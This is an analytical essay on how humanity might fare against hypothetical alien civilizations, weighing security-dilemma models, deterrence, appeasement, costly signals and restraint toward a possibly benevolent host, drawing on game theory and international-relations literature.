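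Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reach a gloomier result for states that are unsure whether offence has the advantage. In their model, attacking is best if offence has the advantage, whatever the other side does. Otherwise, cooperating is best as long as the other side cooperates too. Each state gets a slightly inaccurate signal of which situation it is in. Even when both are certain that cooperation could work, and certain that the other is certain, they both attack because of doubts about whether the other knows they are certain, and so on. A state whose signal is only just strong enough that it might justify cooperation has to worry that the other's signal is weaker and that the other will attack. It therefore attacks too, and the same reasoning then rules out cooperation at every stronger signal. Letting the states talk beforehand often doesn't help.

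The two models differ because Acharya and Ramsay include no situation in which restraint is best whatever the other side does. Fear can therefore spread from the bad cases without any confidence spreading from the good ones. Ou includes cases where a strike is so unlikely to succeed that nobody would launch it, and confidence can spread from those. In Acharya and Ramsay's simplest example, the result also holds only if attacking is already risk-dominant. Their result is therefore a warning about worlds in which strikes usually work, not proof that small doubts ruin restraint everywhere.

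### First contact as a trap of mutual fear

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that contact would put humanity in this position because the two sides could not talk. They adopt the view that words get their meaning from use in a shared context, so people can learn an unknown language only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do. Radio messages that take decades or centuries to arrive don't allow that. Unable to communicate, both sides may fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which fear of attack leads each to attack. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that interstellar contact is an underestimated existential risk, and that spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous.

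Translation probably matters less than this suggests. Even a perfectly translated promise of peace would prove little, since a hostile civilization could send the same one. And mutual ignorance makes striking safer only if strikes usually succeed.

As Dam explains, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis model contact on a two-player game of the Cold War. They warn that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first. Historians and political scientists disagree about how well such a game fits the Cold War. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his surprise that Jervis himself had come to think the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. If the rivalry came from a real conflict of aims, it resembles an encounter with a predator more than one between two frightened civilizations.

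Jebari and Asker (2024) later offered a way out of the security dilemma in *Saved by the Dark Forest*. They point out that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many more. Since none of them has attacked Earth, something may be restraining them, and if so, humanity would not need to strike first. But Jebari and Asker leave open what the restraint is. If civilizations refrain from attacking because the young ones are harmless, a newly armed one could lose its protection.

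*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates the trap with two civilizations that reason about each other. Each civilization's technology grows along an S-shaped curve, and more advanced civilizations can see and strike farther. At each step, a randomly chosen civilization can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target within range and never harms a stronger one. Being destroyed counts as −1, and attacking may carry a moral penalty. A level 1 reasoner assumes that the other civilization acts at random, and a level 2 reasoner assumes that the other is a level 1 reasoner.

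When attacking brought a reward, about half of all actions were attacks, because a strong civilization kept hitting a weak one. When attacking brought neither a reward nor a cost, about a quarter were. With even a small moral cost, attacks became rare. Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilization that expects a weaker one to overtake it:

- If attacking was free, the strong civilization always attacked when there was a chance of being overtaken.
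- If attacking cost each side 0.1 and both knew it, a level 1 reasoner was more likely to attack the surer it was of being overtaken. A level 2 reasoner never attacked, since it understood that the other would have no reason to attack later.
- If attacking cost each side 0.1 but each thought there was a 50% chance that it cost the other nothing, a level 2 reasoner attacked in 14% to 23% of cases when it was most confident of being overtaken. The weaker side, which had almost never hidden before, now hid in 31% to 50% of cases.

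The attack rates in the last case have error margins of nearly 25 percentage points, so they are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen. They suggest that doubt about the other's motives can bring back attacks that understanding had prevented. The title goes further than these results support, because Kuusela and Roy ran the last case only for level 2 reasoners and so could not compare depths of reasoning. In the case that allows this comparison, with known motives and costly attacks, deeper reasoning led to peace.

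The simulation also leaves out most of what makes space unusual. Each civilization knows where the other is, attacks arrive instantly, and an attack on a weaker target cannot fail. In Ou's terms, q is 1, the value most favourable to striking.

Ou's own simulations relax some of these assumptions. In the first, where successors copy the habits of survivors, striking first died out among peaceful civilizations even though strikes succeeded 70% of the time. Most victims had not yet noticed their attackers, so attacking them prevented few strikes and exposed the attacker to others. In the second, where capabilities grow and civilizations calculate whether to strike, peaceful ones struck 68% of those they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1% of their equals and none that were stronger. These attacks did not depend on the presence of hostile civilizations, but they nearly stopped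 when Ou raised the attacker's loss from a strike from 0.05% to 5% of the loss from extinction.

These results give some support to arming. In the second simulation, weak civilizations attract attacks that equal strength would prevent. But a civilization must first survive the period when it is visibly growing and still weak.

### Pre-emptive strikes in the laboratory

Experiments with people also suggest that restraint can fail even when it would benefit everyone. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game in which two players can attack each other. An attacker loses a little, the victim loses much more, and neither gains anything, so both do best if nobody attacks. A significant proportion of participants attacked anyway.

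Fear seems to be the reason. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) used the same game with 176 participants and found that fear led people to attack but spite did not. The opponent's identity seems to matter less. In the 2013 experiment, membership of an arbitrary group did not affect the rate of attack. *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* used a variant of the game with 1,153 Japanese participants and found no significant difference between those who faced a Japanese opponent and those who faced an immigrant.

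The rules of these games give nobody a reason to be hostile, so π should be close to zero and restraint should be an easy equilibrium to reach. Some people strike anyway, which shows how a nervous minority could exist. The players are humans competing for small sums, so the results provide no direct evidence about aliens. They are more relevant to how humans might use interstellar weapons if they had them.

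### The case for deterrence

Korhonen argues that a civilization capable of hitting back would be fairly safe. An attacker escapes punishment only if it does four things: identify every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any third civilization into attacking it. If it is 95% confident of each, its chance of failing in at least one is

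1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.185

With 90% confidence in each, the chance is 0.34. Korhonen compares this with nuclear deterrence on Earth, where one analysis assumed that the ability to destroy any ten cities would deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's population. Korhonen infers that threatening to destroy 1% to 10% of what an attacker has may be enough to deter it.

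Distance makes the attacker's task harder. Even if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light-years apart. An attack would arrive at least 400 years after the target emitted the signals that prompted it, and by then the target might have settlements throughout its system. A few survivors would be enough to renew the threat. Korhonen says 5,000 people growing at 1% a year would become seven billion in a little over 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, which is still very short for a civilization planning for its long-term security.

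The 0.185 is not really a probability of retaliation, though, because, as Korhonen admits, survivors might be unable to hit back or might prefer to hide. The confidence levels are also assumptions, and a civilization with much better intelligence could be surer of success.

The argument also supports preparing to survive an attack more than building weapons now. Much of the attacker's risk comes from what its victim could build later. An unarmed civilization that is likely to leave survivors already poses some of that risk, and an arms programme might bring the attack forward. Korhonen likens a hostile civilization watching Earth to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when the Soviet Union was still developing nuclear weapons. Some American planners favoured attacking before it was too late. As late as 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed President Eisenhower on a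 proposal to provoke a war before the Soviet thermonuclear arsenal grew large. The United States never launched such a war, partly for moral and political reasons that aliens might not share.

### A host too strong to deter

Deterrence also requires that the target can hurt the attacker badly. If a cosmic host controlled a million inhabited star systems and Earth could destroy one of them, even certain retaliation would destroy only a millionth of what the host has. To reach the lower end of Korhonen's range, Earth would have to threaten 10,000 systems.

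Korhonen answers that a host this strong has no reason to attack, because destroying a harmless civilization would not make the host safer. This is a good answer for a host that acts from fear, but not for one that attacks for gain or from ideology. Korhonen does doubt that Earth has much to offer a civilization that could mine empty asteroid belts instead.

A host may also be much stronger than Earth today and still fear what Earth could become. Weapons built now could not deter such a host, but they could confirm its fears. Arming would deter only hosts close enough to Earth in strength to suffer serious harm, and those hosts also have the most reason to fear the weapons.

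### How three hosts would read the same weapons

Ou's threshold can separate these effects if the two sides have different chances of success. Let s be the chance that the host's strike destroys Earth before Earth can reply, and w the chance that a strike from Earth destroys the host. M and K are now the host's loss from extinction and its cost of striking, and r is its estimate of the chance that Earth will attack. A host that acts only from fear does better to strike when

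r > 1 − s + K/(wM)

Better weapons on Earth raise w and so lower the threshold. The threat of retaliation doesn't cancel this effect, because w increases the danger of waiting and the danger of a failed strike in the same proportion. If s is 0.9, K/M is 0.001 and w is 0.001, the threshold is 1.1, which no probability can exceed, so the host never strikes. If w rises to 0.01, the host strikes once it thinks an attack from Earth is more than 20% likely. If w is 0.9, about 10% is enough. New weapons could also raise r.

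A predatory host makes a different calculation. Suppose that it gains G from a successful attack and does not expect Earth to strike first. It attacks when

sG > (1 − s)wM + K

Weapons help against a predatory host, but they have little value if they would not survive its first strike. If G is a hundredth of M and the other values are as before, Earth deters the host once w reaches 0.08. But if the host's strike succeeds 99% of the time, w has to reach 0.89, because Earth could reply to only one attack in a hundred.

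A benevolent host would have its own reasons to object to Earth arming itself. It may be too strong to fear Earth, but other civilizations within reach of human weapons might not be. A host that cares about them would have to consider whether humans could be trusted with such weapons and could avoid accidents. Korhonen imagines a human probe that flies past an apparently empty system and damages a civilization hiding there, which then strikes back to prevent further "attacks". A benevolent host might approve of asteroid deflection because it saves lives, but still want assurance about who controlled it. Weapons able to cross interstellar space would be harder to justify, particularly if the host already protected its neighbours.

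### Hidden weapons and passive shelters

If humanity kept its weapons secret, they would not provoke a fearful host unless it discovered them, but they would not deter a predator either, because a threat works only on those who know of it. A predator might still hesitate in case Earth had hidden defences. Korhonen suggests that a powerful civilization might imitate a weak one to draw out aggressors, so any apparently easy target could be a trap. But a predator would have that worry even if Earth had no weapons, so secret ones add nothing to this deterrent. They would be useful for revenge, or for stopping an attack already under way. If a fearful or benevolent host found them, it would have reason to distrust humanity's other assurances, and hiding them from a simulator would probably be impossible.

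Passive shelters are more promising. Deep refuges and scattered, self-sufficient settlements lower s, the chance that an attack succeeds, without raising w. In the example above, with w at 0.9, reducing s from 0.9 to 0.5 raises a fearful host's threshold from about 0.1 to about 0.5. Shelters also reduce what a predator can expect to gain, and they make retaliation more credible if Earth has weapons. Even if there were no host, they would help against asteroids and other natural disasters.

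Shelters can still look threatening when combined with weapons, because a civilization that expects to survive retaliation can attack at less risk. An underground refuge without weapons threatens nobody, but a settlement around another star would need the fast ships that make Earth look dangerous.

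## Submitting to a hostile host

A civilization that can neither stay hidden nor deter an attacker can still try to avoid an attack by submitting, which political scientists call appeasement. Earth might disarm, hand over resources, accept limits on its growth or obey orders. Whether any of this would help depends on why the host is hostile.

### What submission can change

Hiding makes a host less likely to detect Earth, and submission makes it less likely to destroy Earth if it does. In the notation of Ou's *Dark Forest Theory*, the possibility of detection adds λ(ρD − ρ0) to the chance of extinction, where λ is the chance of detection and ρD and ρ0 are the chances of extinction with and without detection. Halving λ therefore reduces the chance of extinction by as much as halving ρD − ρ0.

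Hiding helps against any host that has to find its targets, but submission helps only against a host that wants something Earth can give. Suppose fearful hosts account for three quarters of the danger after detection, and submission would satisfy all of them and no other hosts. Submission would then reduce the danger as much as concealment that cut the chance of detection by three quarters.

A fearful host wants to be sure that Earth will never harm it or others it cares about. Disarmament and slow growth offer that assurance directly.

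A predatory host wants what Earth has. Submitting means handing it over without a fight, which works only if the host can take it and leave humanity alive. Tribute could satisfy a host that wanted labour or minerals from the asteroid belt, but not one that wanted to take the planet apart for materials.

A malicious host, like the "hostile" in Dam's model, wants its victims to have less. Disarming would give it part of what it wants and no reason to stop. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, defends concessions in many situations but accepts that yielding is never rational if the challenger seeks to destroy its adversary in a single round. This doesn't mean Earth should fight a war it can't win. Only hiding and shelters would help much against this host.

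### How harmless Earth would have to be

Recall that when the two sides have unequal chances of success, a fearful host does better to strike when

r > 1 − s + K/(wM)

Here r is the host's estimate of the chance that Earth will attack, s is the chance that a strike by the host would succeed, and w is the chance that a strike by Earth would succeed. K is what the host loses by striking, and M is what it loses if it goes extinct. The table shows what happens as Earth gives up its weapons, with s set to 0.95 and K/M to 0.001.

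| Earth's chance of destroying the host (w) | Reduction from 0.5 | The host strikes if it puts the chance of an attack above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | none | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 15% |
| 0.005 | 99% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 99.8% | never strikes |

Giving up nine tenths of its striking power barely makes Earth safer. Fear stops being a motive only when w falls below K/(sM), about 0.00105 here. Below that point, the host would lose more by destroying Earth than it could expect to lose by leaving Earth alone. The less the host loses by striking, the more harmless Earth has to be. If K/M were a hundred times smaller, w would have to be about a hundred times smaller too.

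Partial disarmament can backfire, because a weak target is easier to destroy. This is why civilizations in Ou's second simulation attacked much weaker neighbours but seldom their equals. A neighbour with a fifth of one's strength is still a threat, but it is too weak to hit back effectively. The safest positions are near equality and near helplessness, so a civilization that starts near equality and disarms only halfway may end up in more danger than before.

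A promise never to retaliate has a similar flaw if Earth keeps its weapons. The term 1 − s represents the host's fear of a reply if its strike fails. If the host expects no reply, the condition becomes r > K/(wM). With w at 0.5, the threshold drops from 5.2% to 0.2%. The promise would be worth making only if it lowered the host's estimate of the chance of a first strike by at least as much.

### Why growth can undo submission

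Because of the light-speed delay, a host 100 light-years away has to consider what Earth will be like at least 200 years after the moment it observes. If w starts at 0.001 and grows by 2% a year, it reaches about 0.05 in that time, and the host's threshold falls from above 100% to about 7%.

Ou's simulation supports the same conclusion. Civilizations struck a median of 36% of those they found when technology could suddenly leap ahead, and 18% when it could not. When capabilities were fixed and equal, no civilization struck first, and 87% of newcomers survived their first 100 steps, compared with 13% in the standard version. But fixing capabilities at equal levels removes inequality as well as growth, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the danger came from growth alone.

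A host might attack a growing civilization even if it were certain that the civilization would never attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, shows why with a model of two states that know each other's strength and motives perfectly. In each period, the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p1 now and p2 from the next period on. The declining state does better to attack at once if

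δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of war and δ is how much it values the next period relative to this one. Take δ as 0.9 and let the goods in dispute be worth 1 a period, which makes them worth 10 over all time. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from 5% to 10%, an immediate attack pays unless the war would cost the declining state more than 4, or 40% of everything in dispute.

The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would otherwise have to accept. Once the rising state is stronger, it can demand more, and no promise it makes beforehand stops it from doing so. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. Even if Russia never meant to attack Austria and Germany, it would have gained the power to press harder in the Balkans, and a promise not to use that power would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. Humans who promised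 a host that their descendants would remain modest would face the same problem.

Fearon also describes how a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting its new strength, because this can save it from attack. For much the same reason, European states that won territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Earth could accept a ceiling on its expansion, enforced by inspectors or armed probes in the solar system. The host would then lose nothing by waiting, since it could strike later with the same chance of success. But Earth would be permanently at its mercy, and the host would have to be close enough to keep watch, because a host that sees only century-old light could not tell whether humans had kept their word.

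None of this applies to a host so powerful that no plausible growth would let Earth threaten it or bargain with it.

### Words and costly signals

In Ou's model, a promise from Earth that it means no harm would not change the host's estimate of the threat, because a hostile civilization could make the same promise. Acharya and Ramsay prove that, in their model of the security dilemma, talking does not change which outcomes are possible if only one side can speak and it chooses from a finite list of messages. They also point to earlier work by Baliga and Sjöström in which talk does make cooperation more likely, because each state is unsure what arming would cost the other. Even so, a civilization addressing a silent host is in a poor position to benefit from talking.

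A signal can be more informative if the sender has to give something up to send it. Ou shows that peaceful civilizations will send a signal and hostile ones will not if a peaceful sender would give up no more than being trusted is worth, and a hostile sender would give up at least that much. Ou's examples are disarming irreversibly, giving away resources and disclosing technology. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, similarly concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd discusses this in connection with Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

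This is hard to arrange when the reward for being trusted is survival. A hostile civilization would accept almost any loss to avoid destruction, so it would copy any signal that left it able to attack later, but it would have no reason to copy one that permanently destroyed that ability. If Earth sends a signal of the second kind, however, the host no longer needs to learn anything about human motives, because w has already fallen. In the extreme case, then, a gesture reassures a fearful host only to the extent that it makes Earth harmless.

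Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, model what happens when signals are less drastic. Members of two groups meet, generation after generation, and each chooses peace or conflict. Mutual peace is worth 1 to a normal player, attacking a peaceful partner is worth g, which is less than 1, and mutual conflict is worth 0. Choosing peace and being attacked brings a loss of ℓ. A normal player chooses peace only if it puts the chance that the other will do so at

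ℓ/(1 + ℓ − g)

or higher. With g at 0.5, the required chance is 67% if ℓ is 1 and 95% if ℓ is 10. The worse a surprise attack would be, the more convincing a reassurance has to be.

Before the players choose, the older one can send a private message that requires a sacrifice. If the sacrifice is too small, bad players copy the message until it carries no information, and if it is too large, nobody sends the message. In between, normal players sometimes send it after an experience that makes them expect trouble. Some bad players copy them, which keeps the receiver equally willing to choose peace or conflict. Fewer conflicts start as a result, but those that do start last just as long.

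The effects are less predictable if messages can leak. A public reconciliation can lead to permanent peace if it succeeds and permanent distrust if it fails. Humans would have trouble keeping their gestures private, because any host in the right direction with a good enough telescope could see them. If humans disarmed and later rearmed, every such host might learn that human reassurances do not last.

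### Paying a predator

A predator cares less about whether Earth is peaceful than about what an attack would bring. On the same assumptions as before, with G as its gain from a successful attack, its expected profit from attacking is

sG − (1 − s)wM − K

The host will attack unless the tribute is worth at least this much to it. Suppose G is a hundredth of M, and s and K/M are as in the table above. If w is 0.5, attacking would leave the host worse off, so Earth doesn't have to hand over anything. If w is 0.1, Earth has to hand over 35% of what the host could take by force. If w is 0.001, the level of harmlessness that would satisfy a fearful host, Earth has to hand over about 85%.

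Treisman finds the same pattern in a model of a central power that collects payments from weaker parties. The power can demand less from parties that would suffer less from fighting it. Submitting in advance makes resistance hopeless, which lets a predatory power demand more in exchange for peace.

The theory of appeasement mostly concerns states with more choice than this. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, considers a declining state that does not know how much a rising rival wants. Concessions are better than war if the rival's aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, the state does better to fight early, because it is getting weaker. In equilibrium, it generally makes a series of concessions, accepting the risk of a later war on worse terms to avoid an immediate one that may be unnecessary.

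The model can apply to a host in two ways. If Earth is the weaker side and falling further behind, it has reason to stand firm early only if an early war offers some chance of success. It has no such reason against a host that would certainly win whether war came early or late. If Earth is the rising side, the host must decide whether to accommodate a newcomer with unknown aims, and Earth would have an interest in showing that its aims are limited.

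Treisman answers the common objection that giving in to one challenger invites others. In the model, a defender who may be strong or weak faces two challengers in turn. Fighting has a cost and also weakens the defender, so a strong defender wins the full stakes in a first fight but less in a second. Suppose the defender is 80% likely to be strong and would win only half the stakes in a second fight. Fighting the first challenger then cannot deter the second, who knows the defender has been weakened. But if the stakes are between one and four times the cost of a fight, giving in to the first challenger can deter the second. Strong defenders also give in, to save their strength, so a concession does not reveal that a defender is weak.

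According to Treisman, selective appeasement appears to have slowed the break-up of the British Empire, while Spain under Philip IV hastened its own decline by fighting for its reputation regardless of the losses. These cases are relevant to Earth only if there are several hostile powers and Earth is strong enough to deter at least one of them. They give no reason to think that a helpless civilization can protect itself by making concessions.

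### What weak states and weak animals do

Weak states have often tried to stay out of a stronger power's quarrels. E-International Relations, a website on world politics, describes neutrality as a strategy for avoiding wars and gives Ireland and Switzerland as examples of small states that still follow it. Other weak states have sided with the stronger power, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Bavaria allied with Napoleon and gained territory, but it had to send thousands of soldiers to invade Russia in 1812, and it changed sides the following year.

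A weak state can stay neutral only if stronger states tolerate it. When Athens demanded the submission of Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral, its envoys explained that friendship with the Melians would look like weakness to Athens's subjects. The Melians refused to submit, and the Athenians killed the men of the island. A host that rules other civilizations might have the same reason to reject a neutral Earth, even if Earth itself did not matter to it.

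These states could all see their rivals, send envoys and look for allies. Animals are a simpler case because they submit without treaties or promises. Reddon, Ruberto and Reader (2021) review the evidence in *Submission signals in animal groups*. Chameleons and salmon darken when they give up a fight, and their opponents become less aggressive. When a losing male crayfish adopts a female mating posture, both animals fight less and the loser is less likely to die. Accepting submission saves the winner energy and avoids the risk that the weaker animal will win after all.

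Among animals, too, limited submission is unlikely to satisfy an aggressor, according to 2006 work by Matsumura and Hayden that Reddon and colleagues cite. Deception is also risky. When researchers altered chameleons' colouring so that they looked submissive but did not behave that way, dominant chameleons attacked them more than they attacked honest ones.

The comparison mainly supports submitting to a rival. Submission signals pass between members of the same species, which have evolved to recognize them and often gain by keeping each other alive. Groups may need their weaker members for defence or raising young. A host would have no inherited response to a human gesture of submission and might have no use for humans.

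### Hide first, submit if found

The simplest way for an animal to end a conflict is to run away. Reddon and colleagues explain that submission matters most when escape is difficult. Daffodil cichlids, small fish that live in groups, submit more readily when their territory has fewer shelters to flee to.

A similar order makes sense for a civilization. To offer submission to an unknown host, Earth has to reveal itself, and that gives up whatever protection hiding provides. Let λR be the chance of detection if Earth announces its submission now, and λH the chance if it hides. Let ρE be the chance of extinction if a host finds Earth after an early announcement, and ρL the chance if Earth hides and submits only after a host finds it. Announcing early is safer only if

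λR(ρE − ρ0) < λH(ρL − ρ0)

If submission works equally well early or late, submitting early cannot be safer than waiting to be detected, as long as an announcement makes detection more likely and detection adds danger. If an announcement raises the chance of detection from 1% to 5%, early submission has to reduce the danger after detection to less than a fifth of what it would be with late submission. The required reduction is much smaller for a civilization that is almost certain to be noticed anyway. If its chance of detection rises from 90% to 95%, a reduction of a little over 5% is enough.

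Waiting is risky because a fearful host may attack as soon as it finds a target, and a fast projectile might give Earth too little warning to surrender.

Earth can reduce this problem without announcing anything if it does not broadcast, expand fast, or build weapons that could reach others. A host that discovered Earth would then find it already fairly harmless. This restraint does not fully replace an explicit offer, because a distant observer might miss hidden weapons or expect the restraint to end. But it lowers the danger after detection without making detection more likely, so hiding and this form of submission do not conflict.

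Once a host has found Earth and let Earth know it, Earth has little left to hide from that host, and open submission becomes a real option. Earth would still have reason to reply as quietly as possible, by a narrow beam if it could, since others might be listening.

### Escalating demands and orders to harm others

Even a host that accepts submission may make further demands. In the predator example, when w is 0.001, Earth gives up about 85% of what the host could take. The remaining 15% is still worth an attack, so the host can threaten again. The demands stop only when Earth has about 11% left, because the host would then lose more by attacking than it could gain.

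Concessions are more dangerous when they also make the receiver stronger. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought them necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. In later work on bargaining over the sources of military power, Fearon finds that a state can win such concessions a little at a time without war. If a small change in resources greatly changes the odds of victory, the weaker side is nearly or completely eliminated over time. Giving a host a base in the solar system would matter much more than giving it metal, unless it could already destroy Earth at will.

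Survival under a predator might also be of little value. A host could keep humans alive as labour, limit how many are born, or forbid them to leave. People who accepted such terms to save themselves would be accepting them for descendants who had no say. Yielding would keep open any reasonable chance that the host would lose interest or that Earth could later escape. But survival alone would not justify an arrangement that was likely to be permanent and miserable.

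The hardest demands are those that would harm others. A host might order humans to attack another civilization, reveal where one is hiding, or hand over some of their own people. A benevolent host may have some moral claim to obedience, but a hostile one has only its threats. Threats can excuse many acts, such as giving up property or breaking a promise, but they are a much weaker excuse for killing innocent people. English law, for example, allows duress as a defence to many crimes but not to murder.

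Obeying would not clearly produce a better outcome either. If humans destroyed a civilization much like their own to save themselves, they would at best replace one loss with another, and the host could give the same order again. They would also become dangerous to third parties that previously had no reason to fear them. A victim that survived might strike back at Earth, regardless of who gave the order.

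Moral views divide over an order to destroy another civilization when refusal would save nobody, because the host would destroy that civilization itself and then Earth as well. Someone who judges only by results would have a reason to obey, while someone who thinks killing the innocent is wrong whatever the results would refuse. Less extreme orders leave more room for agreement, because humans could give up their own weapons and wealth under threat while refusing to reveal or attack anyone else.

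## What a benevolent host would want

A benevolent host could win obedience without threats, because humans would have good reason to do what it asked. But so far as anyone knows, it has asked for nothing, so people who want to defer to it have to guess its wishes. Depending on what they guess, they might live as quietly as people hiding from a hostile host, or they might spread through the galaxy.

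### The good cosmic citizen

Bostrom starts from the ordinary good citizen, who cooperates, respects other people's interests and contributes to the community without being pushy or using illegitimate means. As its power grows, a civilization that is a good cosmic citizen behaves the same way towards the host. Cosmic norms may let it spend part of the resources it controls on its own purposes, but the norms, not the civilization, would determine the size of that share and how much say the civilization has over the norms themselves. Votes might be allotted per person, per civilization or per joule of available energy, and Bostrom thinks humans should not pick the scheme they like best and insist on it.

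A limited share might not be much of a sacrifice. As Bostrom points out, humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, although the expected number of galaxies is the same.

Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), an earlier set of notes on morality, offers some guesses about what cosmic norms require. Humans should not harm or disrespect anything on Earth that the host is likely to care about. They should cooperate where everyone gains, and secure resources that they later place under the norms' control. Towards the host they should be "compliant, peace-loving, industrious, and humble". Bostrom's example of the right spirit is rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into the house, as a small act of cooperation with whatever larger powers may exist. One can do this without working out the value of a bee, multiplying it by the number of insects one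 could save and devoting one's life to the result.

The bee also illustrates his doubts about hard maximizing, or pursuing a goal as far as possible. In the 2024 paper, Bostrom suggests that this attitude might itself be wrong, that the host might judge how a civilization reached a decision as well as the decision, and even that game theory may be morally suspect. If so, a civilization that calculated whether a first strike would benefit it might lose the host's respect even if it concluded that one would not. But the suspicion can hardly cover all strategic thinking, since Bostrom himself describes rescuing the bee as playing "C", the usual label for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. A civilization would also be a worse citizen if it never considered how its actions looked to a frightened neighbour.

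A more serious problem is that these guesses would fit almost any ruler. A predator would also want compliant, industrious subjects, and the resources they gathered for it would be tribute. Bostrom is aware of the danger. In his account, norms develop through agreements in which the powerful have more say, and he asks whether this is too close to the Athenians' maxim at Melos, that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise, for instance because one elite faction needs popular support against another, or because some of the powerful care about the weak. This makes a benevolent host possible, but it doesn't show that the actual host is benevolent.

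### Reasons for the host to favour restraint

A host that wishes everyone well has to protect civilizations from one another. The universalists described by Baum and colleagues might do so by destroying an expansive civilization while they still could. Baum and colleagues therefore recommend that humans limit their growth and their damage to ecosystems. They especially emphasize greenhouse gases, because observers on other planets can detect changes in the atmosphere, though they accept there may be much stronger reasons to cut emissions. A host that valued ecosystems more than civilizations might object to the damage humans have already done.

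Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that fast-growing civilizations may not last, which is another reason to expect powerful ones to favour slow growth. The argument that aliens should have filled the galaxy by now usually assumes exponential growth. In Michael Hart's version from 1975, a civilization colonizes the hundred nearest stars, each colony does the same, and a frontier advancing at a tenth of the speed of light crosses most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. Haqq-Misra and Baum reply that human populations that expand exponentially often exhaust their resources, while others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, do not expand exponentially. If aliens face similar limits, those that still exist may be slow growers or the remnants of collapsed empires. Haqq-Misra and Baum think a sustainable humanity could still colonize space.

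Arithmetic supports part of this. Humans use about 20 trillion watts. If that grew by 2% a year, it would equal the output of the Sun in about 1,500 years and the output of a hundred billion Suns within 3,000. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no ship could reach that many stars in time. Growth at this rate has to end within a few thousand years, whether or not a host objects.

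But expansion can continue after exponential growth has stopped. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a civilization that lets its frontier grow exponentially but restrains growth wherever resources run short. The paper also argues that sustainability cannot explain the empty sky if it limits only some civilizations, and only before they settle other stars. Haqq-Misra and Baum claim only that the absence of visible aliens makes it more likely that humans need sustainable development to avoid collapse.

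Even if all surviving civilizations grow slowly, they may have no rule against growing fast. They might let fast growers collapse, unless the fast growers would overrun their neighbours first. The sustainability argument is therefore better evidence about which civilizations survive than about what norms they uphold.

If the zoo hypothesis is true, the host's own behaviour is a more direct clue to what it values. The astronomer John Ball named the hypothesis in 1973, when he suggested that aliens had set Earth aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) traces the idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2023) argue that the only alternative is a galaxy with extremely few other technological civilizations or none, and that exploration may show which is true within half a century. The slow-growing civilizations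 that Haqq-Misra and Baum describe seem to be a third possibility.

If the zoo hypothesis is true, somebody has left the solar system's resources alone for a very long time and kept everyone else away from them. Critics object that a single dissenting group could break such an arrangement. This makes the hypothesis less likely, but if it is true, the rule is probably strict and enforced. Civilizations that showed such restraint would be unlikely to welcome a newcomer that took everything it could reach. Their rule might not apply to humans within the solar system, but it probably would if humans travelled to other stars.

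The keepers' view of broadcasts is less clear. Baum and colleagues list several things they might be waiting for, including sustainable development, international unity and the start of a messaging programme. Only the last favours broadcasting. In one scenario, a sustainable civilization hides to see whether humans can become sustainable on their own before developing interstellar travel. Such a host would care a great deal about restraint and might not care about messages at all.

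Robin Hanson describes a host with an explicit ban on expansion in *UFOs*, an essay on his blog Overcoming Bias. He supposes that life began on a planet he calls Eden, and that a rock carried it to the crowded cluster where the Sun formed, where it spread to planets around several of the Sun's sibling stars. In his scenario, one of those planets produced a civilization millions of years ago, which then came looking for Earth. Since the galaxy looks untouched, Hanson infers that this civilization forbids mass expansion and the dismantling of planets and stars. It wants humans to obey the same rule but prefers not to force them, so it gives them brief glimpses of its technology, hoping they will admire the civilization and copy its ways.

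Hanson places the next nearest aliens many galaxies away, so only one civilization has to keep the rule. This partly answers the objection about dissenters. He offers the story to make sense of UFO reports and claims only that it isn't crazy. But UFO reports are poor evidence for something so elaborate, and the galaxy would look just as untouched if nobody else lived in it.

In Hanson's conjecture, the older civilization might ban expansion because of environmental values, or to make regulation easier, or to protect its rulers' status, which independent colonies would threaten. In a longer version on Overcoming Bias, the civilization also keeps weapons near Earth, ready to destroy humanity if humans get out of control. A host that protected only its rulers' status would not be benevolent, but it would ask for the same restraint as one that wanted to preserve the galaxy. Humans could therefore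 comply without knowing the motive, if they knew the rule. But Hanson worries that a very old and rigid government might be bad at communicating, so humans could break the rule without ever having learned what it was.

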